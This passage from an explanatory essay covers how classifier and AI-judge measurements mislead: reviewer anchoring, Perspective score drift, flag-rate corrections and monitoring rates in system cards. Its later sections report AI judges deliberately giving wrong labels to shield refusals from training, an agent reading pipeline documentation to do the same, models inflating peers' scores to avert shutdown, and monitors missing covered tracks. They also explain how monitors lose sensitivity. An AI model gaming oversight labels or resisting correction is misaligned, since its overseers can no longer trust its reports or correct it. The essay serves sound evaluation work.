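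Suppose an investigator seizes a laptop. She first records where she found it, when, and who was present. She connects its disk through a write blocker, a device that lets her read the disk without altering it, and makes a complete copy. She checks the copy against the disk by comparing their hashes. The original then goes into a sealed, tamper-evident bag in secure storage, and analysts work only on copies. A log records everyone who handles the original or opens a copy, with the time and the reason.

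None of this would have helped Mayfield, because the image file never changed, and hashes taken on arrival and in May would have matched. The FBI at first blamed an "image of substandard quality" and its lack of access to the plastic bag, but the Inspector General rejected both explanations. The image had a resolution of more than 1,000 pixels per inch, which met the profession's guidelines, and outside consultants said that an examiner could have identified Daoud from it. Access to the bag would not necessarily have helped, since the arrangement of the prints on it did not prove that one hand had made them all.

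A chain of custody shows that two people examined the same object, but not whether either of them read it correctly or whether the second reading was independent of the first. It remains essential where someone could have altered the record, a problem that also arises in the OpenAI and Hugging Face investigation. A laboratory could also apply custody to the reading itself. If Green had lodged a hash of his first notes with a colleague before opening Mayfield's print, others could later have verified what he recorded before seeing it.

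### Reviewers who see the score first

In the online shop from the first section, an analyst opens a conversation about a leaking kettle and sees "policy violation, 0.91" before reading it. She is in much the same position as Massey. Even with a perfect sealed transcript, her verdict will be a poor check on the classifier if the score has already influenced it.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this effect in a preregistered experiment with 410 online workers. The main task was to label 200 excerpts from community conversations about health and vaccination, using a list of 20 themes. Five people labelled each excerpt. Some worked unaided, and others first saw labels suggested by GPT-4. Majorities chose 40 per cent of GPT-4's suggested labels in the unaided group, and between 81 and 87 per cent in the groups that saw the suggestions.

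The next result matters more for anyone auditing a classifier, because GPT-4's score rose without any change in its labels. Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4 had an average F1 score (which combines false alarms and misses into a number between 0 and 1) of 0.47 when graded against the unaided workers, and 0.79 when graded against workers who had seen its labels. The theme "basing decisions on data" also appeared 4 times in the unaided labels and 19 times in the assisted ones, which would have changed an analyst's conclusions about the speakers.

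The shop could make the same mistake. In the first section's example, only about 15 of every 100 flagged conversations were real violations. If reviewers who saw the scores accepted 40 of the 85 false alarms as violations, the shop would conclude that 55 per cent of its classifier's flags were correct.

The suggestions may have improved the workers' labels, since the themes were subjective, unaided workers often disagreed with each other, and GPT-4 may sometimes have had the better reading. That would be a reason to use GPT-4's labels, but not to grade GPT-4 against people who had copied from it.

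Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) used a task with right answers in *Bias in the Loop*, asking 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures, supposedly extracted by an AI, against tables from company reports. Participants caught 82 per cent of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31 per cent of errors that they could find only by applying the written rules. Everyone saw an AI answer, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of anchoring from the difficulty of the task. The result is still worrying for the shop, because noticing the missing photograph of the kettle also requires applying the rules.

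People rejected fewer of the AI's figures when Beck and colleagues required them to supply the right figure after each rejection. Overall accuracy did not suffer, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. A bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference. A review form that requires a written justification only for overruling the classifier will probably make the classifier look better.

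Both experiments used online workers and short items. Trained analysts reading long agent transcripts may be harder to sway, or easier if they are tired, so the size of the effect on them is unknown. It is reasonable to expect some effect, given what happened to experienced fingerprint examiners.

The simplest protection is to hide the score from reviewers. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of a language model's errors, an outside annotator worked from a form that omitted both the experimental condition and the result of an automatic filter, so the blinding was "a property of the file and not of an instruction". This is better than asking reviewers to ignore a number they have already seen. AI judges need blinding too. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) gave five models pairs of summaries written by the same language model, but labelled one summary in each pair as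 the work of a more traditional system. Under the ordinary prompt, revealing the labels shifted between 29 and 51 per cent of the judges' probability towards the verdict the labels favoured.

Hiding the score is not quite enough in the shop, because the review queue contains only conversations the classifier has flagged, and the reviewer can infer the verdict from seeing a conversation there. The shop can fix this with the Inspector General's approach, by adding some unflagged conversations to the queue.

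The time this takes depends mostly on how many conversations people read. Hiding the suggestions need not slow them down. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, workers took 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions, although an extra question about the suggestions may explain the difference. Hiding suggestions may slow the review of long agent transcripts, since a judge that flags the suspicious lines can save a reviewer an hour of reading.

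Large platforms already avoid having people read everything. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes a video-moderation system that automatically accepts an AI model's most confident labels, sends uncertain ones to people, and checks a sample of the accepted ones. The shop could keep its ordinary queue, with scores, for urgent decisions and review a sample blind. At five minutes each, reading all 5,850 flagged conversations in a quarter would take about 490 hours. Reading a random 300 of them, mixed with 100 unflagged ones, would take about 33 hours and let the shop estimate the share of correct flags to within roughly four percentage points. Each reviewer would save a verdict before seeing the score. If she then changed her mind, the shop would store the new verdict beside the old one.

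## Toxicity scores that changed when the classifier was updated

A classifier can score the same text differently after its owner retrains it. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured how much this had happened with Perspective, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that gave each text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that would probably drive people out of a discussion. News sites used the scores to moderate comments, and researchers used them to compare language models. The researchers often copied scores from earlier papers instead of scoring the texts again.

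### The same texts in 2020 and 2023

Many of those comparisons relied on RealToxicityPrompts, a 2020 dataset of 100,000 sentences from web pages, with 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale. Each sentence is split into a prompt and a continuation. To test a language model, researchers give it the prompts and score what it writes next.

In February 2023 Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same sentences with Perspective. The number of prompts scoring above 0.5, the cut-off for calling a text toxic, had fallen by 46 per cent, from 21,744 in 2020 to 11,676. The paper gives the fall as 49 per cent, which doesn't match its own counts. The number of full sentences in the top quarter of the scale had fallen from 25,000 to 5,228.

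Many of the biggest changes look like corrections. The score for a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for one about arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. In the other direction, 232 prompts went from non-toxic to toxic, and the largest rises were for slurs and inventive swear words that the 2020 version had scored as harmless. Jigsaw had probably improved its classifier, which made the old scores misleading.

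The team then turned to HELM, a Stanford benchmark that compared 37 language models. HELM scored each model's outputs only once, when it added the model, so its table mixed scores from different versions of Perspective. HELM had been running for less than six months when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs in April 2023. The rescoring gave 13 models a new value on HELM's main toxicity measure, the fraction of outputs that Perspective classifies as toxic, and changed the rank of 24 models. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 35th place to 23rd (the least toxic model comes first) as its score fell from 0.107 to 0.090. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, kept its score of 0.101 but dropped three places because other models had moved past it. The least toxic models hardly moved, so the old table was still adequate for identifying them.

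### Why nobody could convert the old scores

The scores of single texts moved by as much as 0.86 in one direction and 0.77 in the other, so the effect on a model's score depended on what that model tended to write. Researchers therefore could not correct for the update with a fixed adjustment.

UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic, shows how the classifier's updates could distort a comparison. Its published results were only a few months old when they were rescored, but its *expected maximum toxicity* (the highest score among 25 attempts at the same prompt, averaged over prompts) fell from 33.2 to 23.6 per cent. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement from Jigsaw that explained so large a drop. Yet UDDIA looked more toxic relative to its rivals than before, because its paper had taken the rivals' scores from a 2021 publication.

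Rescoring only some of the texts caused a subtler error. Researchers usually report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, and many scored their models' outputs with the updated classifier but sorted the prompts by their 2020 scores. This made models look safer than they did when the prompts were rescored too, presumably because the "toxic" group still contained thousands of prompts like the one about the football club, which models usually continue harmlessly.

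Pozzobon and colleagues could find all this out only because other researchers had published the texts along with the scores. They recommend that authors release both, with the date of scoring. The date isn't quite enough, because HELM and RealToxicityPrompts could have recorded different scores for the same output on the same day. HELM stored the score for the first passage that Perspective picked out of a text, while RealToxicityPrompts used the score for the whole text.

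A classifier that is never updated would keep rating the football club as toxic, so it is better to update it, keep the old versions available, and record which version produced each score. Perspective's users could not do this because Jigsaw offered no access to earlier versions and warned that scores might change without notice.

### What the closure of Perspective does to published scores

Jigsaw announced in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that Perspective's last day will be 31 December 2026. It cites lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind and offers no direct help with moving to another one.

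Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study the API, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models. Nobody outside Google will be able to check the scores in those papers. Outsiders have been unable to check the older papers' scores for years, because Jigsaw replaced the versions that produced them.

Anyone who has the texts can still score them with a different classifier and check whether a paper's ranking of models holds up. But checking whether the paper reports Perspective's scores correctly, or whether a disagreement came from the texts or the classifier, requires both the texts and the classifier that originally scored them.

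Hartmann and colleagues have preserved some of Perspective's output. They ran 77 datasets through it and published 5.9 million scores, which can serve as a fixed baseline for later classifiers. To protect privacy and respect the datasets' licences, they released record identifiers instead of texts. Readers have to get the texts from the original datasets, where some social media posts may no longer be available. For those posts, the archive will hold a judgment but not the raw text it was based on. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the model versions themselves, which would be a much better solution.

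The problem will outlast Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues point out that OpenAI's moderation service has a model name ending in "latest", and OpenAI can change the model that name refers to. They have the same worry about guard models that follow a written policy, because people rarely track prompt versions.

### How the flag rate depends on the classifier

A company that monitors its own model usually tracks the share of outputs that its classifier flags, which is a simpler measure than an average score. This share depends on the classifier as well as the model.

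Let *p* be the share of outputs that really are violations, and *q* the share that the classifier flags. *Se* and *Sp* stand for its sensitivity and specificity, as in the refund example. Violations make up *p* of the outputs and the classifier flags *Se* of them, which contributes *p·Se* to the flag rate. The remaining 1 − *p* are harmless, and the classifier wrongly flags 1 − *Sp* of those. Adding the two gives

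q = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

To get from flags back to violations, multiply out the brackets and collect the terms in *p*:

q = p(Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp)

and therefore

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction to AI judges and credits it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. The correction fails when *Se* + *Sp* = 1, because the classifier then flags harmless outputs at the same rate as violations, and its flags carry no information about *p*.

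Suppose a company's model produces 10 million outputs a month, of which 0.1 per cent, or 10,000, are violations. The company uses classifier A in May and switches in June to classifier B, which is better in both respects.

| | Classifier A (May) | Classifier B (June) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | 0.999 | 0.9995 |
| Violations flagged | 9,000 | 9,500 |
| Harmless outputs flagged | 9,990 | 4,995 |
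| Total flags | 18,990 | 14,495 |
| Violations missed | 1,000 | 500 |

The model behaved exactly as before, but the dashboard shows a 24 per cent fall in flags, which somebody will probably read as better behaviour. Classifier B found 500 more violations than A but raised about 5,000 fewer false alarms, so the total fell. The correction recovers the true violation rate in both months. For May it gives (0.001899 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.000899 / 0.899, or 0.1 per cent.

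The same switch could also hide a real rise in violations. If violations had risen by 47 per cent in June, to about 14,730, classifier B would have produced roughly 18,990 flags, and the dashboard would have stayed flat.

Pozzobon and colleagues suggest that benchmarks like HELM keep a fixed control set of texts as a safeguard and rescore it whenever they add a new model. The company could do this too, but it would need to compare the results text by text. Suppose its control set contained 1,000 known violations and 100,000 harmless outputs. If classifier A flagged 900 of the violations and 100 of the harmless outputs, and classifier B flagged 950 and 50, both totals would be 1,000. Anyone who looked only at the totals would conclude that nothing had changed.

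### Correcting for a judge's errors

The correction needs only three numbers, but when violations are rare, one of them, the classifier's specificity, must be known extremely precisely. If classifier A's specificity were 0.9985 instead of 0.999, the same 18,990 flags would imply about 4,440 violations instead of 10,000. If it were 0.998, the formula would give a negative number of violations.

The company would have to estimate the specificity from hand-labelled outputs. Among 10,000 harmless outputs, classifier A would flag about ten, give or take six by chance. The standard error that Lee and colleagues derive implies that this uncertainty alone would leave the company unable to tell whether there had been 3,000 violations or 17,000.

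Lee and colleagues mostly consider an easier problem, where a judge marks a model's answers as correct or incorrect and both are common. In their example, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 passes 30 per cent of answers, and about 200 human-labelled answers are enough for a confidence interval less than ten percentage points wide. The correction matters a great deal here, because this judge would pass 30 per cent of the answers from a model that got every one wrong. But an interval nearly ten percentage points wide is useless for measuring a violation rate of 0.1 per cent.

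Measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for every model saves hand labelling. Lee and colleagues show that this works even if the models differ in how often they are right, provided that the judge's chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested that condition on exam questions and found a case where it fails badly. When Mistral Large judged biology answers, *Se* + *Sp* − 1 was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison that used a single set of error rates for both models, the corrected result favoured the wrong model with high confidence. In Fiedler's simulations, a large enough mismatch made the corrected comparison worse than the uncorrected one.

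The company in the example would face the same risk whenever it released a new model, even if it did not change its classifier. An AI judge's error rates can also depend on what its prompt implies about the consequences of a label. Fiedler recommends checking the judge separately on each model before sharing any correction between models, which reduces the labour that sharing saves.

### When only the flagged outputs survive

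The company can avoid the problem with specificity by reviewing a random sample of its flags, as the shop could. The share of flags that are correct is the classifier's *precision*. A sample of 1,000 of May's flags would give a precision of about 47 per cent, plus or minus three percentage points, so the company could estimate that classifier A had caught about 9,000 violations, give or take about 600.

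Measuring a classifier's precision, the share of flagged outputs that are real violations, requires only the flagged outputs, and a company might well keep only those to save space and protect privacy. But the classifier's sensitivity, the share of violations it catches, can't be measured from that archive because the missed violations have been deleted. If the classifier caught 9,000 violations, the archive would look the same whether it missed 1,000 or 90,000.

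Rescoring the May archive with classifier B would not make May and June comparable either. Classifier B can remove flags from the archive but cannot add any, because the company deleted everything that classifier A did not flag. If the two classifiers' mistakes are unrelated, B will flag 8,550 of the archive's 9,000 violations and about five of its 9,990 false alarms, giving a corrected May figure of 8,555. Compared with that figure, June's 14,495 would show a false rise of 69 per cent in place of the false fall. Real classifiers share many of their mistakes, so the false rise would probably be smaller, but the company could not find out by how much. Pozzobon and colleagues could not have counted the 232 prompts that became toxic on rescoring if RealToxicityPrompts had left out texts that Perspective had once scored as harmless.

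### What sample an auditor needs

If the company keeps everything, an auditor can look for the misses directly, but they are hard to find. Classifier A's 1,000 misses lie among 9.98 million unflagged outputs, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain one on average, and there is a 37 per cent chance that it would contain none. As a rule of thumb, if *n* random items contain no cases, the true rate is probably below 3/*n* (with 95 per cent confidence). An auditor who finds no misses in a sample of 10,000 can therefore conclude only that there are probably fewer than about 3,000 in total, which means sensitivity could be as low as 75 per cent.

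The sample has to be much bigger to be useful:

- With 30,000 unflagged outputs, the auditor has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one miss.
- With 150,000, she should find about 15, which would place the sensitivity between roughly 86 and 95 per cent.
- With a million, she should find about 100, and the range narrows to between 88 and 92 per cent.

Reading 150,000 outputs at a minute each takes 2,500 hours, so few companies would do it every month. But a company could make a later audit possible at fairly low cost by saving the full text of a random 1.5 per cent of the unflagged outputs before deleting the rest. An auditor would then have her 150,000 outputs to read, and the company could rescore them with a new classifier. How long to keep the sample is a separate decision, and providers' retention periods vary.

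An auditor can also save time by sampling where misses are likely. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 misses are among the 100,000 unflagged outputs with the highest scores, just under the threshold. A random sample of 10,000 from that group would contain about 80 misses. The other 200 would be scattered among nearly 9.9 million outputs that the classifier scored as clearly harmless, and no random sample of practical size is likely to find many of them. These misses may also matter most if they belong to a kind of violation that the classifier wasn't trained to detect.

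A second source of reports can help with those. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade news site. This test is fair because the employees did not use the monitor's scores to pick cases, but it is limited because employees mostly report behaviour that is easy to notice.

### Very low rates in system cards

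Developers now publish monitoring rates far below the 0.1 per cent in the example. These appear in *system cards*, which describe a new model's tests and risks. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026) gives several for the company's internal use of that model and its earlier versions. Attempts to get round restrictions appeared in less than 0.01 per cent of completions (single responses from the model), and clearly dishonest behaviour in less than 0.0002 per cent. Clear cases of the model covering its tracks, all from earlier versions, appeared in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic adds that this last rate may be higher in other settings.

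Some of these rates are per completion and others per transcript, and the difference is large. If each transcript contained 100 completions and no transcript had more than one bad completion, a rate of 0.01 per cent per completion would be 1 per cent per transcript.

To confirm by reading that the rate was below one in a million, an auditor would, by the rule of thumb above, have to read three million random transcripts and find no cover-ups. The accuracy of the published rates therefore depends on how much the monitor misses. Anthropic's alignment risk update for Mythos Preview, a companion document, has a good deal of evidence about this.

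The main monitor is another model, Claude Opus 4.6. A second stage removes about 95 per cent of its flags as likely false positives, then summarises the rest so that researchers can pick out the worst. The later version of the monitor caught every transcript in a synthetic set showing dangerous or scheming behaviour. It caught 87 per cent of a harder set, but only 63 per cent after Anthropic put 200,000 tokens of harmless text in front of each transcript. The monitor's sensitivity evidently varies with the transcripts it is tested on, so no single value can be used in the formula.

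To test the second stage, Anthropic inserted five transcripts from an internal exercise into a day's traffic, and four of them came through. With only five trials, the true share could plausibly be from 28 to 99 per cent. If it were 28 per cent, the published rates would rise less than fourfold, and dishonest behaviour would still be very rare. The evidence is weaker for kinds of misbehaviour that Anthropic did not think to plant.

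Anthropic's researchers also spent tens of hours reading transcripts from training and from automated audits. They chose a substantial minority of these at random, by text search, or by other methods that did not rely on a model's scores, and they saw few important misses. This is the right kind of check, but it can only reveal fairly common failures. At five minutes per transcript, fifty hours of reading would cover 600 transcripts, and finding no misses among them would show only that the miss rate is probably below 0.5 per cent.

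The rates are much less useful for seeing whether behaviour has changed. The first-stage monitor flagged 0.3 per cent of internal traffic early in the deployment. Anthropic then replaced it with a version that reasons before answering, and the share rose to 1 per cent. The traffic had also changed, so the rise cannot be attributed to the model. Running the later monitor over a stored sample of the early traffic would help to separate the effect of the new monitor from that of the change in traffic. Anthropic also regularly updates the second-stage filters without measuring how many real cases the new filters remove. On two occasions the model accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The first stage flagged both incidents, but neither reached a researcher through the pipeline, probably because the second stage concentrates on more dangerous kinds of behaviour. These incidents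 would therefore appear in a count of first-stage flags but not in a count of what reached researchers.

Later system cards still include figures that readers might use to compare models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 (2026) reports attempts to get round restrictions, together with some rarer misconduct, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions, a rate it describes as comparable to that of Mythos 5. Anthropic's card covering Mythos 5.1 (2026) gives the same figure. This figure is an upper limit, so one model's rate could be ten times another's with both still below it. To rank the models, a reader would need the actual rates, measured with one version of the monitor on similar work.

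Even when the same monitor checks two models on identical tasks, the flag counts may not be comparable, because the new model can be harder to monitor than the old one. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. It also reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, which could by itself reduce the number of flags.

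## AI judges whose labels depended on how the labels would be used

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found several AI judges whose mistakes depended on how their labels would be used, whereas an ordinary classifier makes the same mistakes whatever its labels are used for. They kept the transcripts fixed and changed one sentence about what would happen to the labels, and Claude Mythos Preview's error rate rose from 16.7 to 85.6 per cent.

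The researchers, some of them at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, came across the problem while reading transcripts from their audits of AI models in simulated workplaces. In some runs, a Claude model stopped or delayed an experiment that would have harmed fictional AI subjects, although its operator had told it to go ahead. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge mislabelled some of these transcripts.

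### The same transcripts with a different sentence

For a controlled test, the researchers picked 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as an agent, refuses an instruction on ethical grounds. Ten concern experiments designed to cause distress in AI models, and eight concern systems for surveillance of citizens. Each judge had to label the agent "compliant" or "non-compliant" with its operator's instructions. Because of the refusals, the right answer was always "non-compliant". The researchers labelled the transcripts by hand, and judges from OpenAI and Google agreed with their labels.

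The researchers told each judge that it was a classifier in its own developer's post-training pipeline (the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text). In the standard condition, they added that "non-compliant" transcripts would become negative examples, to discourage similar behaviour in future models. Labelling a refusal accurately would therefore help discourage such refusals. In the reversed condition, they said that "compliant" transcripts would become the negative examples, and in a third condition they left the consequence out. Each judge made 90 calls per condition, an average of five per transcript.

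Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6 per cent of calls in the standard condition, 27.8 per cent when the prompt mentioned no consequence and 16.7 per cent when the consequence was reversed. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 74.4, 18.9 and 3.3 per cent. The other three Claude judges were wrong in 62.2 to 83.3 per cent of standard calls and 22.2 to 38.9 per cent of calls with no stated consequence.

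The errors judges made when no consequence was stated look like ordinary misreadings of a vague question. Some judges, for example, counted an agent's refusal of a harmful order as compliance with a higher safety rule. Lynch and colleagues accept that "compliant" is a defensible answer for a few of the transcripts, where the agent escalated a concern or followed a later instruction. But a judge that had settled on one reading of the question would have applied it in all three conditions.

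The low error rates in the reversed condition are weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem, because "non-compliant" was both the true label and the label that would protect the refusals. A judge could reach it by reading the transcript or by considering how the label would affect training. Opus 4.8 made fewer errors in this condition than when the prompt mentioned no consequence, which suggests that some of its correct labels in the reversed condition also depended on how they would be used.

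Judges from other developers did much better in the standard condition. Gemini 3.1 Pro was wrong in 1.1 per cent of calls, GPT-5.5 in 11.1 per cent, DeepSeek V4 in 12.2 per cent and Kimi K2.6 in 14.4 per cent. Lynch and colleagues warn against reading these results as a ranking. They had selected refusals about AI welfare and surveillance, subjects that Claude models often treat as morally important, and had not searched as hard for subjects that might sway a GPT or Gemini judge.

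### Whether the judge's reasoning reveals the problem

The Claude judges often wrote that they were considering how the labels would be used. In one call, Mythos Preview wrote that "a literal answer would be NON-COMPLIANT" and that this label would teach future models not to refuse, then answered "compliant". In one surveillance case, Sonnet 4.6 called the labelling task "a sophisticated attack on the training pipeline itself".

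That last remark suggests another explanation, that some judges took the prompt for an attempt at manipulation and resisted it. This might matter for deciding how to retrain the judge, but it makes little difference to anyone relying on the labels. Those judges could have declined to answer, but they returned wrong labels that looked like any others.

The published reasoning is also only a summary, which the developer's public interface provides instead of the model's full chain of thought. Even the full chain of thought may not reflect what produced the label. The comparison between conditions is stronger evidence, because the labels changed when only the consequence changed.

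An earlier experiment found a similar effect, but the judges' reasoning showed no trace of it. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) asked three open-weight judges to rate 1,520 fixed responses as safe or unsafe. Some prompts added that models with low scores would face retraining or permanent shutdown, or that models with high scores would be released to millions of users. In the paper's tables for the two safety benchmarks, the share of "unsafe" verdicts fell in 46 of 72 comparisons, rose in 16 and stayed the same in ten. Each judge's average fall was only about 2 to 3.5 percentage points. The largest single fall was from 33.1 to 23.3 per cent, when a version of DeepSeek-R1 judged subtly harmful responses.

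These judges tended to become more lenient whichever consequence the prompt mentioned, whereas the direction in which the Claude judges' labels shifted depended on the consequence. Gupta and colleagues then searched DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for words such as "retrain", "decommission" and "consequence", and found none. A keyword search can miss paraphrases, so this result doesn't quite establish that the judge never mentioned the consequences. Still, a company that monitors its judges only by reading their reasoning could miss such an effect.

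### A stricter rubric and permission to decline

Lynch and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was a stricter rubric, under which an agent that refuses, delays or questions an instruction, even for ethical reasons, counts as non-compliant. This closed the loophole about higher safety rules. The second remedy kept the original question but added a third permitted answer, "decline to label".

Both greatly reduced the number of wrong labels. The table converts the published percentages for two of the judges into numbers of calls, out of 90 in the standard condition.

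| Judge and remedy | Wrong label | Right label | Neither label | Share of returned labels that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, stricter rubric | 6 | 16 | 68 | 27% |
| Mythos Preview, may decline | 4 | 0 | 86 | 100% |
| Opus 4.8, stricter rubric | 6 | 83 | 1 | 7% |
| Opus 4.8, may decline | 15 | 0 | 75 | 100% |

The stricter rubric worked well for Opus 4.8, but Mythos Preview mostly stopped giving either label. Lynch and colleagues found that when the Claude judges gave neither label, most of the outputs were deliberate refusals rather than formatting errors. They consider refusal acceptable because Anthropic's published principles for Claude allow it to object openly.

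When allowed to decline, the Claude judges usually did, and none of them ever returned the correct label. Sonnet 4.6 gave the wrong label in 26.7 per cent of calls. When the researchers reversed the consequence, no Claude judge gave the wrong label in more than 3.3 per cent of calls, so the remaining errors also depended on how the label would be used. GPT-5.5 never declined and was right 86.7 per cent of the time.

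An archive that discarded the declined calls would be badly misleading here. For Mythos Preview it would contain only four labels, all "compliant", from 90 readings of transcripts in which the agent had refused. The rate of wrong labels per call fell from 85.6 to 4.4 per cent, which looks like an improvement, but every label in the archive would be wrong. A pipeline therefore needs to store "declined" as a separate result and send those transcripts to a person or a different judge.

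### How this differs from ordinary error

A judge's labels should change when its rubric changes, but not when only the planned use of the labels changes. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gave four judges a more lenient rubric and found that between 32.0 and 70.5 per cent of their verdicts changed. At least 99 per cent of those changes went from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should.

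Judges also change their answers at random. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), 21.2 per cent of a judge's verdicts on individual prompts changed when the researchers reran an identical comparison of two closely matched models. The overall score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points because most of the changes cancelled out. A single label that flips after the judge's prompt is changed is therefore weak evidence that the new prompt caused the flip. Errors that depend on how the label will be used all go in the same direction, so they shift the overall score, and collecting more labels does not remove them.

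Judges like these also make the correction formulas from the previous section unreliable, because those formulas need an error rate measured under the conditions of use. Suppose a developer tests Opus 4.8 on refusals like those in the experiment, without mentioning training, and finds that it catches 81 per cent of them. The developer then uses it in a training pipeline and explains in the prompt what the labels are for. The judge now catches at most 256 of 1,000 refusals. Dividing by 0.81 to correct for missed refusals gives an estimate of at most about 316, less than a third of the true number. The overall error would be far smaller in ordinary traffic, which would contain few transcripts of this kind, but it would occur in the cases where the judge's assessment of what the model should have done differs from the developer's.

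Leaving out of the prompt how the labels will be used is a sensible precaution, like hiding the classifier's score from a human reviewer, but it may not be enough if the agent can find that information elsewhere. Lynch and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 a simulated coding job that included labelling transcripts. It read the pipeline's documentation, worked out that "non-compliant" labels would be used to train against refusals, and submitted "compliant" labels instead.

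### What to store with each label

No one could have learned any of this from the label alone. A reader who also had the transcript could see that the label was wrong, but would probably blame a vague rubric or a weak judge. Lynch and colleagues could identify the cause because they had the transcript and the judge's prompt, reasoning and label, and could rerun the same transcript with a different prompt.

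The stored prompt should be the whole text that the judge received, including any remarks about the setting. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* changed one sentence outside the rubric, so its three conditions would have looked identical in an archive that kept only the rubric. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that judges shifted their verdicts when someone asserted that a fault was present, and shifted them more when the claim was attributed to an expert than to an earlier AI judge. The shop from the first section could save each version of its prompt template once and link each judgment to the version used, which would avoid storing every transcript twice.

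The judge's settings belong in the record as well. Lynch and colleagues first ran Opus 4.8 with a limit of 10,000 tokens per call and measured an error rate of 50.0 per cent. Many calls reached the limit before the judge finished deliberating, so they produced no label and did not count as errors. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, nearly all the calls finished and the measured rate rose to 74.4 per cent, because the shorter limit had cut off many of the judge's wrong answers. Without the settings and the unfinished outputs, anyone comparing the two rates would have wrongly concluded that the judge had become less accurate.

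A separate program usually turns the judge's text into a label, and it can add errors. Gupta and colleagues' program searched for the words "safe" and "unsafe", then for other patterns, then for a numerical score. If all of these failed, it had GPT-4o-mini read the text and supply a verdict, so a label stored under DeepSeek's name could be GPT-4o-mini's interpretation. They report extracting a verdict from every call, yet their tables list only nine to 13 DeepSeek-R1 verdicts for some groups of 80 responses. The tables alone do not show what happened to the others. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) ask for logs of this step. They found that having judges debate each other could change many decisions, but that without such logs nobody could attribute the changes to the debate.

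A judge's written explanation can expose a wrong label even when it does not mention the consequence. In another experiment, Lynch and colleagues asked an auditing agent to run a simulated test, write a report and then label the model it had tested. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 accurately reported that the model had refused to execute an experiment, then labelled it "compliant". In the standard condition, Opus 4.6 mislabelled all ten of its runs, Sonnet 4.6 mislabelled seven of ten and GPT-5.4 mislabelled none. When the consequence was reversed, the agents mislabelled none of 30 runs. An auditor could find such contradictions by comparing the reports with the labels, but the labels alone would show the models as compliant.

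Keeping detailed records of an AI judge's calls is practical, at least for research. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of the effects of replacing one judge with another, released all 14,882 of its judge calls with raw outputs, model identifiers and random seeds.

### Checking one judge with another

Stored calls also allow a second judge to label the same transcripts. A second Claude model would have been a poor choice in this experiment, since all five leaned the same way and their agreement would have looked like confirmation. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, raises this concern about Anthropic's evaluations in general, because many of the evaluators come from the same family as the model under test. A judge from another developer is a better check, though it may have untested biases of its own.

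Related behaviour does appear in other model families. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), researchers found models inflating the scores of weak AI peers to keep them above the shutdown threshold. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication covering models from five developers, also found models resisting a peer's shutdown. The models protected a human employee at risk of dismissal about as much, so the behaviour may have little to do with loyalty to other AIs.

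Anthropic ran a narrower test on a later model, Mythos 5.1. It asked the model to grade transcripts of bad behaviour and varied whether the prompt attributed them to Claude or to another developer's model. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient towards Claude, but only by 0.1 points out of ten. Because the test didn't vary how the grades would be used, this small effect is compatible with a large one in the other experiment. Neither the Mythos 5.1 system card nor the one for Opus 5 has a section on labels that depend on their use. Anthropic also used Opus 4.8 as a rater during Mythos 5.1's training, to detect when Mythos 5.1 was reasoning about how it would be graded. Nothing suggests that those labels were wrong, and they concern a different question from the refusals.

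A company that has kept its transcripts and prompts can run the consequence test on its own judge. The judge would label a few hundred transcripts, including some that touch on values it might defend, several times with the production prompt and several times with the consequence stated in that prompt reversed. If the labels differ much more between the two prompts than between repeated runs of the same prompt, they depend on what the prompt says about how they will be used.

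## Agent test runs graded again from stored transcripts

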